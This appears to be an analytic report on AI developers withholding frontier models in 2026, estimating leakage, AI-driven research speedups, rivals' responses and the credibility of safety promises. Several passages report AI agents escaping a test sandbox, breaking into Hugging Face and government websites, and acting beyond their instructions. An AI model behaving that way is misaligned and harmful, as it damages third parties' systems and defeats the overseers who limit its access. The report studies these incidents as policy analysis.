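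Theft could shorten the lead far more. A rival that stole the weights would catch up as soon as it had set up the hardware. With a six-month lead, a 5% chance of this means an average loss of 0.3 months, though the actual loss would be either nothing or almost the whole lead. Thieves don't necessarily need the weights, since a recorded conversation about methods could help a rival as much as a new employee would. In 2025, NBC Miami reported that Anthropic would sweep its offices for hidden devices.

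The table gives rough estimates of how much time the other leaks save a follower that would otherwise need six months. As in the previous section, these are judgements.

| Source of leakage | Announced hold, months saved | Secret hold, months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, safety documents and published results | 0.2 (0 to 0.5) | 0 |
| Selected partners | 0.1 (0 to 0.3) | 0 |
| Staff who change employer | 0.3 (0 to 0.9) | 0.3 (0 to 0.9) |
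| Accidental exposure | 0 | 0.1 (0 to 0.3) |
| Total of the central estimates | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Staff change jobs whether or not the company releases its model, so holding the model back can't stop them from taking what they know to rivals. By the earlier central estimate, a release would save the follower 1.2 months, but the follower already gains about 0.3 months of that from the announcement of the hold and from the partners. Holding the model back therefore protects a little under a month of the lead.

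### How much AI speeds up the developer's research

The developer's gain from using the model is harder to estimate, and the early evidence was poor. Anthropic reported that staff using Mythos thought it made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research doubts the figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and reports that better-informed employees put it closer to 1.5. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for using a similar staff survey in its February risk report. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably.

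Counting the work that AI does avoids some of these problems. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. As Liberty points out, the ratio of agent work to human work doesn't mean research was moving 3.1 times as fast. Agents may do work that nobody would have bothered with before, or be slowed by the same shortage of chips as everyone else.

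METR tried to measure the acceleration itself. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied test scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

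The main comparison is between the period since October 2025 and the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace of progress, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range from other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

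METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

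METR saw nothing that would obviously stop the acceleration over the next year. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also notes that a chart of Anthropic's public models alone could show steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are added. A rival that tracks only the leader's public models could therefore miss the acceleration that is leaving it behind.

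### When a hold widens the lead

A lead grows only if the leader moves faster than its rivals, but METR compared Anthropic's pace with Anthropic's own past pace. If a follower has also doubled its pace, the gap in capability stays the same and the lead in months halves, because work that once took the follower six months now takes three.

METR's figures give a rough ceiling on the advantage. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would work at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes its progress about two-thirds faster. A leader would have that advantage only over a follower with no AI tools. Real followers have their own unreleased models and can buy the leader's older ones, so a single withheld model adds much less. An unreleased model that is about a month ahead, like Model 2, might add 10% to the leader's pace, and a jump as large as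 the one to Mythos might add 25%. These are guesses, but the 50% in the first version of the January example looks high.

An insider's account of Astra suggests that keeping a model inside can bring a large advantage for some kinds of work. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote in September that before its general release, when others couldn't use it, Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage". He said productivity had risen so much that the company had brought some of its plans forward by six months. But Sottiaux has a product to promote, and shipping software early isn't the same as making research discoveries early.

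Let *L* be the lead at the start of a hold, *v* the leader's research speed relative to the follower's, *t* the length of the hold in months and *k* the months that leaks save the follower. At the end, the lead is

*L* + (*v* − 1)*t* − *k*

If the leader starts six months ahead, holds its model back for six months and loses the 0.6 months estimated above to leaks, a 10% research speedup leaves the lead at six months, because the gain and the leaks cancel out. A 25% speedup raises it to 6.9 months. Liberty asks whether a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". On these numbers, the lead grows if the unreleased model speeds up research by more than about 10%. The formula also leaves out compounding. If the leader finishes a successor during the hold and uses that too, *v* rises and the lead grows faster.

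A growing lead also gives the developer more reason to break its promise. In the earlier preemption game, releasing first became more profitable than waiting once the lead passed 7.7 months. With a 25% advantage and the same rate of leakage, the lead would pass that threshold about five months after the hold in the example ended.

### The sales and feedback the company gives up

The most obvious cost of holding back a model is lost revenue. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At tenfold growth, revenue more than triples in six months. If holding back a model froze monthly revenue for those six months, the company would take in six times its starting monthly revenue instead of about eleven times. This is an extreme case, because older models keep attracting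 customers. But revenue pays for chips, so lost sales can eventually slow research too.

A shortage of chips reduces this cost. Leicht argues that when computing power is scarce, serving customers and developing models compete directly for it. A company that can already sell everything its chips produce loses only the extra revenue the new model would have earned. If the new model would earn 20% more per chip, holding it back costs the company a sixth of the revenue it could have had. If customers leave, the company can use the idle chips for research. This extends its lead and partly makes up for the lost revenue, at least until the company has to pay its next bill for chips.

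The company also loses data from outside users. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Anthropic's own products among the sources of its training data. Staff can supply plenty of feedback on coding and research, but they are a poor substitute for users such as lawyers, nurses and teenagers. The company can recover some of this data by giving the new model tasks that the old one failed in conversations with customers. It can't learn as easily how people would misuse the new model. That matters for the safety work that is supposed to end the hold, and is a good argument for admitting a limited group of outside users.

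Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. A company growing as fast as Anthropic probably loses more from delaying a release than its slower-growing rivals would. But if it uses the model internally in the meantime, it may lose commercial ground while its technical lead grows.

### Fourteen days without the new model

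Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a frontier-advancing model for capability research targets this internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. During the wait, staff can still use the new model for other work, such as safety research, and continue capability research with the previous model.

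The previous model is what makes the wait so cheap. If the new model would make research *g* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days costs the company

*w*(1 − 1/*g*) days of progress

A 14-day wait sets research back by 1.3 days if the new model would make it 10% faster, 2.8 days if 25% faster, and seven days if twice as fast. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate because even six generations of models would gain only 84 days. He acknowledges that this estimate is generous, since it assumes no progress during the waits. Six waits would gain 42 days if each generation doubled the speed of research, and 17 days if each made it 25% faster.

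Simulations with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, give results of a similar size. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, finds that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic's six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks that figure is slightly low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say longer waits gain less than one might expect for the same reason, which is that research continues with a model that is only slightly behind.

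A wait can also stop a release hold from widening the lead, but only if the wait is long. The next table shows the lead after a six-month hold that started with a six-month lead, before subtracting any leakage.

| Wait before using the model for research | Lead if the model makes research 10% faster | Lead if it makes research 25% faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 months | 7.5 months |
| 14 days | 6.6 months | 7.4 months |
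| 60 days | 6.4 months | 7.0 months |
| 90 days | 6.3 months | 6.8 months |
| The whole hold | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group Fast.ai, proposed a stronger rule when Fable 5's restrictions came to light. In a post quoted by Fortune, he argued that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it. In the example with a 25% advantage, this would make the follower faster, and the lead would shrink to 4.5 months instead of growing to 7.5. The frontier would more likely slow down than stop, because the leader could carry on with its second-best model and a follower could eventually overtake it, though Howard thought the frontier would by definition stop advancing. His rule also requires a release, so it can't be applied to a model that is too dangerous to sell.

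The effect of a wait depends largely on which models it covers. Lifland's estimate for longer waits assumes the rule applies to every incremental improvement. Anthropic's rule starts when the company finishes training a model it considers an advance on the frontier. A company could follow such a rule but weaken it by using partly trained versions for research, or exploratory models that each improve only slightly on the last. To avoid widening the lead, the wait would have to cover those models too, and last until the follower had a research tool about as good.

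## Checking the record: what rivals did when models were withheld

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models or training runs in 2026, so there are now real cases to compare with the estimates. For each hold, the useful facts are what the company held back and why, how long it waited, what its rivals had, what they did next, and what ended the wait. There is also a simpler case from 2019.

### GPT-2 in 2019

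In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but kept the full version to itself because people might use it to write fake news. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, OpenAI began releasing larger and larger versions in May and released the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

By then OpenAI was no longer the only developer with such a model. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own full-size copy, trained with donated computing time. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought the staged release had done little good because the work was "very easily replicable". The Decoder suggests that the alternatives were probably part of the reason OpenAI ended its hold, though it had never promised to do so when others caught up.

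OpenAI had made copying easy by describing the model's design and training data in a paper and holding back only the finished model. Developers now publish much less about their methods, and no pair of students could afford to rebuild a frontier model, so six months is a poor guide to how long a copy would take today.

### The holds of 2026

| Hold | What the company held back | Main reason it gave | Length | What ended it |
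|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos | General release | Hacking ability | February to June | Stronger safeguards against hacking |
| OpenAI, Astra | Release, and part of the model's training and testing | Hacking ability | August 7 to September 3 | New safeguards, with the strongest hacking abilities limited to trusted testers |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Unauthorised behaviour | September 28 to about November 17 | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra |
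| Anthropic, next generation of Claude | Start of pretraining | Security of the weights, and alignment | November to January at the earliest | Has not ended |
| Anthropic, new frontier models | General release | Filters against misuse need improvement | Disclosed on November 30 | Has not ended |

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February, according to a post by Amodei that Constantin (2026) describes in *I take responsibility*. On April 7 the company gave a version called Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations so they could find and fix security holes in their own software and in widely used free programs. It made Mythos-class models generally available in June.

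Mythos Preview's danger was easier to demonstrate than GPT-2's. The Decoder reports a test in which Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote two working attacks on the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview wrote 181. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he thought the caution was probably justified this time.

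Amodei counts the whole period from February to June as a hold, which overstates the delay because some weeks of testing and internal use are normal. If ordinary preparation would have taken six weeks, safety concerns added about two and a half months. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to make Mythos Preview generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*.

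Graham expected other companies to release similar models in six to 18 months. But an unnamed source in the same Axios article said OpenAI was already finalising one, which it would offer only to a small set of companies. OpenAI had also reportedly finished pretraining its next major model, and Altman had told employees to expect a "very strong model" in a few weeks. OpenAI can't have built any of this in response to the April announcement, because training takes months. Its decision to limit access might have been a response, though it already had a programme that gave selected customers access to its cybersecurity models.

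News like this would give a company good grounds to end a promise that depended on its lead. In the earlier example, a single rumour took the leader from 50% to 80% confident that its rival had caught up. Anthropic still kept Mythos-class models off the market for about two more months, which is some evidence that restraint can survive news of a close rival. But this rival was also planning to keep its own model off the general market, so waiting was less risky for Anthropic.

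Chinese developers took longer. In October Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security holes. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and six months after it announced one, at the low end of Graham's range.

The earlier estimates suggest, roughly, that the hold delayed GLM-5.3's near match by perhaps three and a half weeks. On the central estimate, a release cuts a follower's remaining time by a fifth. A follower that took eight months, with a release after the first four, would therefore have needed nine months without any release and a little over seven with a release in February. The delay could have been close to zero if GLM-5.3's developers learned little from Claude.

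Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up a "significant chunk of a several-month model lead" in return. He is defending his company's record, and he presumably means its commercial lead, since Anthropic's researchers had the model throughout.

### Astra, and a rival that carried on

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a different, still unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, explains that a model reaches this level if it can find unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets given only a general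 goal. OpenAI had rated all its earlier models at least one level lower.

OpenAI's rules then required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, the company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Many other Astra jobs were waiting for more secure computers. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

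This was a release hold combined with a partial development delay. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

OpenAI was not the leader at the time, so a promise to wait only while ahead would not have restricted it. Altman admitted in August that the company had fallen behind rivals such as Anthropic (Qureshi, 2026, *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox*).

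Anthropic, the actual leader, did not join the pause. On August 14, a week after OpenAI's first announcement, it published a 186-page risk report and said it had no need to pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* pointed out that the two companies had swapped their usual roles. Anthropic can hardly have written such a long report in a week, so its conclusion was probably not a reaction to OpenAI, though it had time to reconsider after the announcement and did not.

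The same risk report disclosed Model 2, so both companies had strong unreleased models that month, but only OpenAI was holding one back for safety. An analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that not pausing internally "would most likely propel" Anthropic "to reach AGI first". AGI means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

Nothing that dramatic appeared in the next few weeks. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing the slowdown, and it set a new record on Epoch AI's index. A two-week pause was too short to show up in the index anyway, since scores rose by only about 0.8 points every two weeks at the past year's pace.

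OpenAI released Astra before it had finished its safety work. On August 18, 16 days before the release, Mia Glaese, one of its safety leaders, had said, as quoted by Forkast, that "we are very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI decided on Astra's release separately from its most ambitious training run, so it could sell the model with filters and limits on hacking while that run was on hold.

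### September's launches and another hold

In early September, the week OpenAI announced that Astra's release was near, Anthropic released updated versions of Claude Fable and Mythos with looser filters. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that the filters would trigger 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and about 60% less often on cybersecurity for some users. Anthropic had described its June release as "deliberately more conservative", and customers had complained that it refused legitimate requests. The change may reflect more accurate filters, commercial pressure or both. Anthropic must have prepared the change before Astra went on sale, but it had known for weeks that Astra was coming.

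Astra quickly won customers. It soon accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

On September 12, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. A week later, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. The story, which ran in The Straits Times as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), relied on three unnamed sources. One of them said Anthropic was assessing the model's safety as part of the decision.

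Anthropic did release Claude Opus 5.5 that month, though Reuters had not named the model under discussion. Amodei could want everyone to slow down and still refuse to fall behind alone without contradicting himself, and a player in either of the two games at the start of this report would do the same. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, supported his call, but this did not commit either of them to stopping anything.

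OpenAI soon held back again. In late September it disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by getting into government websites without permission, and it paused training of its most advanced models. On September 28 it announced that it was also delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour, according to AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

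This time OpenAI had the top public model, though Claude Opus 5.5 had the same score on Epoch AI's index. Rivals kept releasing models. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the same month, and Claude Fable 5.2 took the record on November 9. OpenAI's next Astra release was GPT-6.2, about 50 days after the announced delay. The company appears to have skipped 6.1.

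Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have made OpenAI lose its public lead for about a week in November. It may also have made no difference, because Astra might not have beaten Fable 5.2. OpenAI accepted that risk while it was in first place and its rivals were only weeks behind.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, so part of the delay may already have passed by then. GPT-6.2 Astra came out while the delay was still secret, so its release was not a response to the delay.

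Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January. Rojas also reports that the company has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, has limited internal use of one frontier model until it has done more testing, and is moving more than 100 technical employees from model development to safety and security work. These staff moves could slow model development for longer than the six-week delay.

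But Anthropic has not stopped its smaller research projects, which Amodei says will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) disagreed about how much delay is left. One suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause.

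The first reader has a point, because Anthropic can improve the unreleased November model in Kaplan's charts while it waits. I expect the delay to set its progress back by less than six weeks, although the limits on internal use might add to that.

OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions OpenAI's September delay but no new one to match Anthropic's. Altman and Brockman also praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, which suggests they were not offering to wait for Anthropic.

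Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers had apparently not announced a matching delay by December 5, but five days is very little time to change a training schedule, let alone announce the change.

### Safety exits and competitive exits

No company in these cases said it would stop waiting if a rival caught up. OpenAI wanted stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run. Anthropic's delay ends in January or later, once the company is satisfied with its security and alignment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. The companies claim that all the holds in the table work this way.

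Both companies do have written clauses about competitors. Anthropic's is the lead clause in Appendix A. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's August statement does not mention that clause, and Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as a voluntary step towards legislation.

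OpenAI also had a simpler way to avoid the framework's limits, because it controls the framework and could change it. It was rewriting the document while the Astra hold was in force, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or reaching dangers that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the text in 2023. It announced stricter monitoring and security at the same time, so it was not obviously trying to escape its own rules.

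The record therefore includes no test of an exit condition, but it does include companies that waited when a clause tied to their lead would have let them carry on. OpenAI was behind in August and barely ahead in September. Amodei wrote in his November essay that even the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. He also wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, and he did not make this depend on competitors.

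These holds were small sacrifices compared with the one Anthropic promises in Appendix A. The training delays lasted weeks, and the four-month hold on Mythos applied only to its release. A company that accepts a six-week delay in a close race might still refuse to wait a year with a long lead, when it would have much more to lose.

### How quickly rivals answered

The next table gives the response lags in 2026. The scores are from Epoch AI's index. Some lags are ranges because only the month of a release is known.

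| First release | Rival's release | Response lag | How close the match was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos-class models, June | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | 2 to 3 months | Took the record |
| Anthropic's Mythos-class models, June | GLM-5.3, by October | Up to 5 months | Nearly equal at exploiting security holes |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | Claude Opus 5.5, September | Less than 4 weeks | Same score |
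| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, October 13 | 40 days | 3 points lower |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 9 | 67 days | 5 points higher |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 9 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, by November 17 | About 8 days | Roughly level |

The first lag is an upper limit, because OpenAI may have matched Mythos in some respects with an earlier model. The two shortest lags are under a month and a half, the point at which going first became advantageous in the version of the preemption game with yearly model generations. If the companies expect each other to respond that fast, neither would gain much by rushing a release.

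But a short lag doesn't prove that the second company was responding. Anthropic released something in September, October and November, so one of its releases would have closely followed almost any launch by a rival. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about 75 days apart. If Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 at a random moment in that period, OpenAI's next model would have followed within eight days about 11% of the time. The short lag is therefore only weak evidence that one company timed its launch around the other's.

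These lags also measure how quickly companies launch models, which can be much faster than building them. OpenAI had most of GPT-6.2 Astra before Fable 5.2 appeared, and Anthropic is unlikely to have built Opus 5.5 within four weeks of Astra's release. The Mythos case gives a better idea of building time. Anthropic first had such models in February, and OpenAI took six to seven months from then to put one on sale that clearly overtook them. Anthropic began selling Mythos to the public about four months into that lead.

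The launch lag measures how fast a rival with a finished model can respond to a release. The building time measures how long a leader can hold back its model before a rival without a comparable model builds one. A leader that mistook an eight-day launch lag for the length of its lead would conclude that it had no time to wait.

### Other reasons for the same decisions

Rivals were only one of these companies' concerns. Both also had reason to show the government that they could restrain themselves, whatever their competitors were doing. OpenAI told the White House in advance that it planned to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, in the same week that the Trump administration briefed companies on a way of evaluating models before release. It announced the delay the day before AI executives met the president.

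OpenAI's August and September pauses followed security incidents. A company whose agents have just broken into other people's computers has to repair its test systems, even if it has no rivals. Anthropic's November delay is different because, according to Amodei, no incident or suspected incident prompted it.

A shortage of chips may have been another reason not to offer Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Anthropic planned to charge its partners $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. If the prices reflect the cost of running the model, it needs a lot of computing power.

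Anthropic also held a share offering during this period, and was reportedly weighing a launch while it prepared the offering. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company raised $81 billion on November 19. It announced the training delay 11 days later, when the new money made a delay easier to afford. Altman had said on September 12 that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because safety concerns made it a bad time. That removed one source of pressure on OpenAI before the GPT-6.1 decision.

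The rivals' behaviour supports only modest conclusions, because it has many possible causes and there are few cases. No major rival seems to have announced a slowdown within a month of the Mythos, Astra or GPT-6.1 holds. If each hold had a 50% chance of leading a rival to announce one, there would be a 12.5% chance of seeing no such announcement after all three. If the chance were 30% per hold, that figure would be 34%. The record is therefore some evidence against the view that rivals readily follow a leader that waits, but it can't rule out that they sometimes do.

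Anthropic's November delay could even be a late example. In August, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said "It will take more than a unilateral temporary pause" in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Less than four months later, Anthropic, which had refused to pause, was delaying its own training. OpenAI's pauses might have made that decision easier by slowing Anthropic's closest competitor. But Anthropic had gained money, a new model and new critics in the meantime, and any of these could also explain the change.

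There is no clear sign that rivals sped up because of a hold either. They kept releasing models, but they had already been releasing them quickly. Budgets are set well ahead, so a follower could hardly have changed its spending during the 27-day Astra hold. To tell whether a rival changed its effort, one would have to compare its schedule and budget before and after it heard of a hold, and nobody has published such a comparison.

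The January start date may offer a better test. Anthropic's rivals know more than a month in advance that its next large run won't begin before then, so they have some time to move up or delay their own runs. If OpenAI and Google admitted outside evaluators, as Anthropic has, the evaluators could compare the companies' plans from before November 30 with what they actually did.

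## Testing whether the promise will be kept

No outsider could have forced Anthropic or OpenAI to keep holding back their models in 2026, and Anthropic might have to give up far more to honor its lead clause. A rival that plans around the clause needs some reason to believe Anthropic will honor it.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a promise influences other people only if they expect the promiser to keep it even when that hurts the promiser. The surest way to create this expectation is to give up the ability to do anything else. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. Schelling also observed that a company benefits when others can sue it, because they can then trust its contracts. A developer that can rewrite its own safety policy can still back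 out of its promise.

### What a reputation is worth

A company that could break its promise may still keep it because it will need people's trust later. Let *G* be the gain from breaking the promise and *c* the monthly loss afterwards, as customers, recruits and officials stop believing the company. At a monthly discount rate *r*, a permanent loss of *c* a month is equivalent to losing *c*/*r* today, so the company keeps its promise if *c*/*r* is larger than *G*.

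In the preemption game with a 12-month response lag, releasing first was worth 525 and holding was worth 500, so the gain from releasing first, *G*, is 25. At 2% a month, a loss of 0.5 a month cancels that gain. That is only 5% of the 10 a month the company earns while both hold, but the required loss rises quickly under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Monthly loss needed to deter a breach | Share of monthly profit |
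|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds out at once, and the loss is permanent | 0.5 | 5% |
| There is only an even chance that anyone finds out | 1.0 | 10% |
| Everyone finds out, but reputation matters for only 12 more months | 2.3 | 23% |
| An even chance of discovery, and only 12 months that matter | 4.7 | 47% |

The last row may be the closest to the lead clause. A breach would be hard to see, because the clause ends once Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead, and outsiders can't easily show what its executives believed. The clause also applies only when a company is close to automating AI research. Executives might then expect the next year to decide the race, and so care less about what people think of them afterwards.

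The holds of 2026 are some evidence of good faith. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader is sincere, and expects an insincere leader to wait only when it gives up little by waiting. If a sincere leader would accept a six-week hold 95% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time, seeing the hold raises the rival's estimate to 61%. A year-long hold that a sincere leader would accept 80% of the time, and an insincere one 10%, would raise it to 89%. No developer has yet provided this stronger kind of evidence.

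Schelling suggested dividing a large promise into small steps, so that each side can test the other without risking much. Repeated short waits could build trust. They are less useful if the last step is worth far more than all the others, because a company could behave well until then.

### Who can change the words

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, so it matters who controls the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

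Ordinary shareholders therefore can't vote out a board that holds back a profitable model. Most listed companies lack this protection, but it doesn't stop the founders and directors from ending the hold themselves. The trust already existed in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its blunter promise to pause. Executives would give up some of their freedom to change course if changes to the lead clause required the trust's consent, not just consultation.

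Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. Directors could defend either decision, to hold a model back or to release it, as a reasonable balance, so a rival can't infer much from the duty about whether the company will keep its promise.

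### What the law punishes

Some safety promises have legal force. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York both require frontier developers to publish a safety framework. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine would be about a thousandth of one percent of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed.

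Besides the size of the fine, another weakness of SB 53 is that a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state therefore enforces whatever the company currently promises. In December 2025 Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for the California law and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking a clause that appears only in the voluntary policy may not violate the law, though lying about it could, because SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

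Securities law became relevant when Anthropic listed its shares on November 19. Investors can sue over materially false or misleading statements, and the damages could be far larger than a state fine. Anthropic would be taking a serious legal risk if it told investors that it was holding back a model while secretly preparing to sell it, but changing an honest plan isn't fraud. Investors who sue over ordinary misstatements usually also have to show that they lost money when the truth came out. If ending a hold raised the share price, they would have little basis for a claim, even if the decision harmed rivals or the public.

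All these laws make it riskier to break a specific promise than a vague one, and none requires a company to promise to wait. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to leave words like "significant lead" undefined.

### What investors, staff and customers do

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on November 30, the day Amodei announced the training delay. One morning's rise is weak evidence that investors reward restraint. It was only the stock's seventh trading day, so nobody knew how much the price normally moved. If daily moves had a standard deviation of 5%, the price would move at least 7% up or down about one day in six without any news.

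Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them and some experts were doubtful, but investors who believed them might have bought shares for that reason. Others might have liked Amodei's proposal for a law that would also slow competitors. A better test would compare many announcements by several listed developers, after subtracting the movement of the wider market. Even that would provide little evidence of how investors would react to a year without a new model.

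Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Altman wants OpenAI to be able to "make confident safety decisions" before it goes public. This suggests that he expects public shareholders to make restraint harder. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it already had to please investors as a private company.

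Employees know much more than investors about what a company is holding back. In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some people thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

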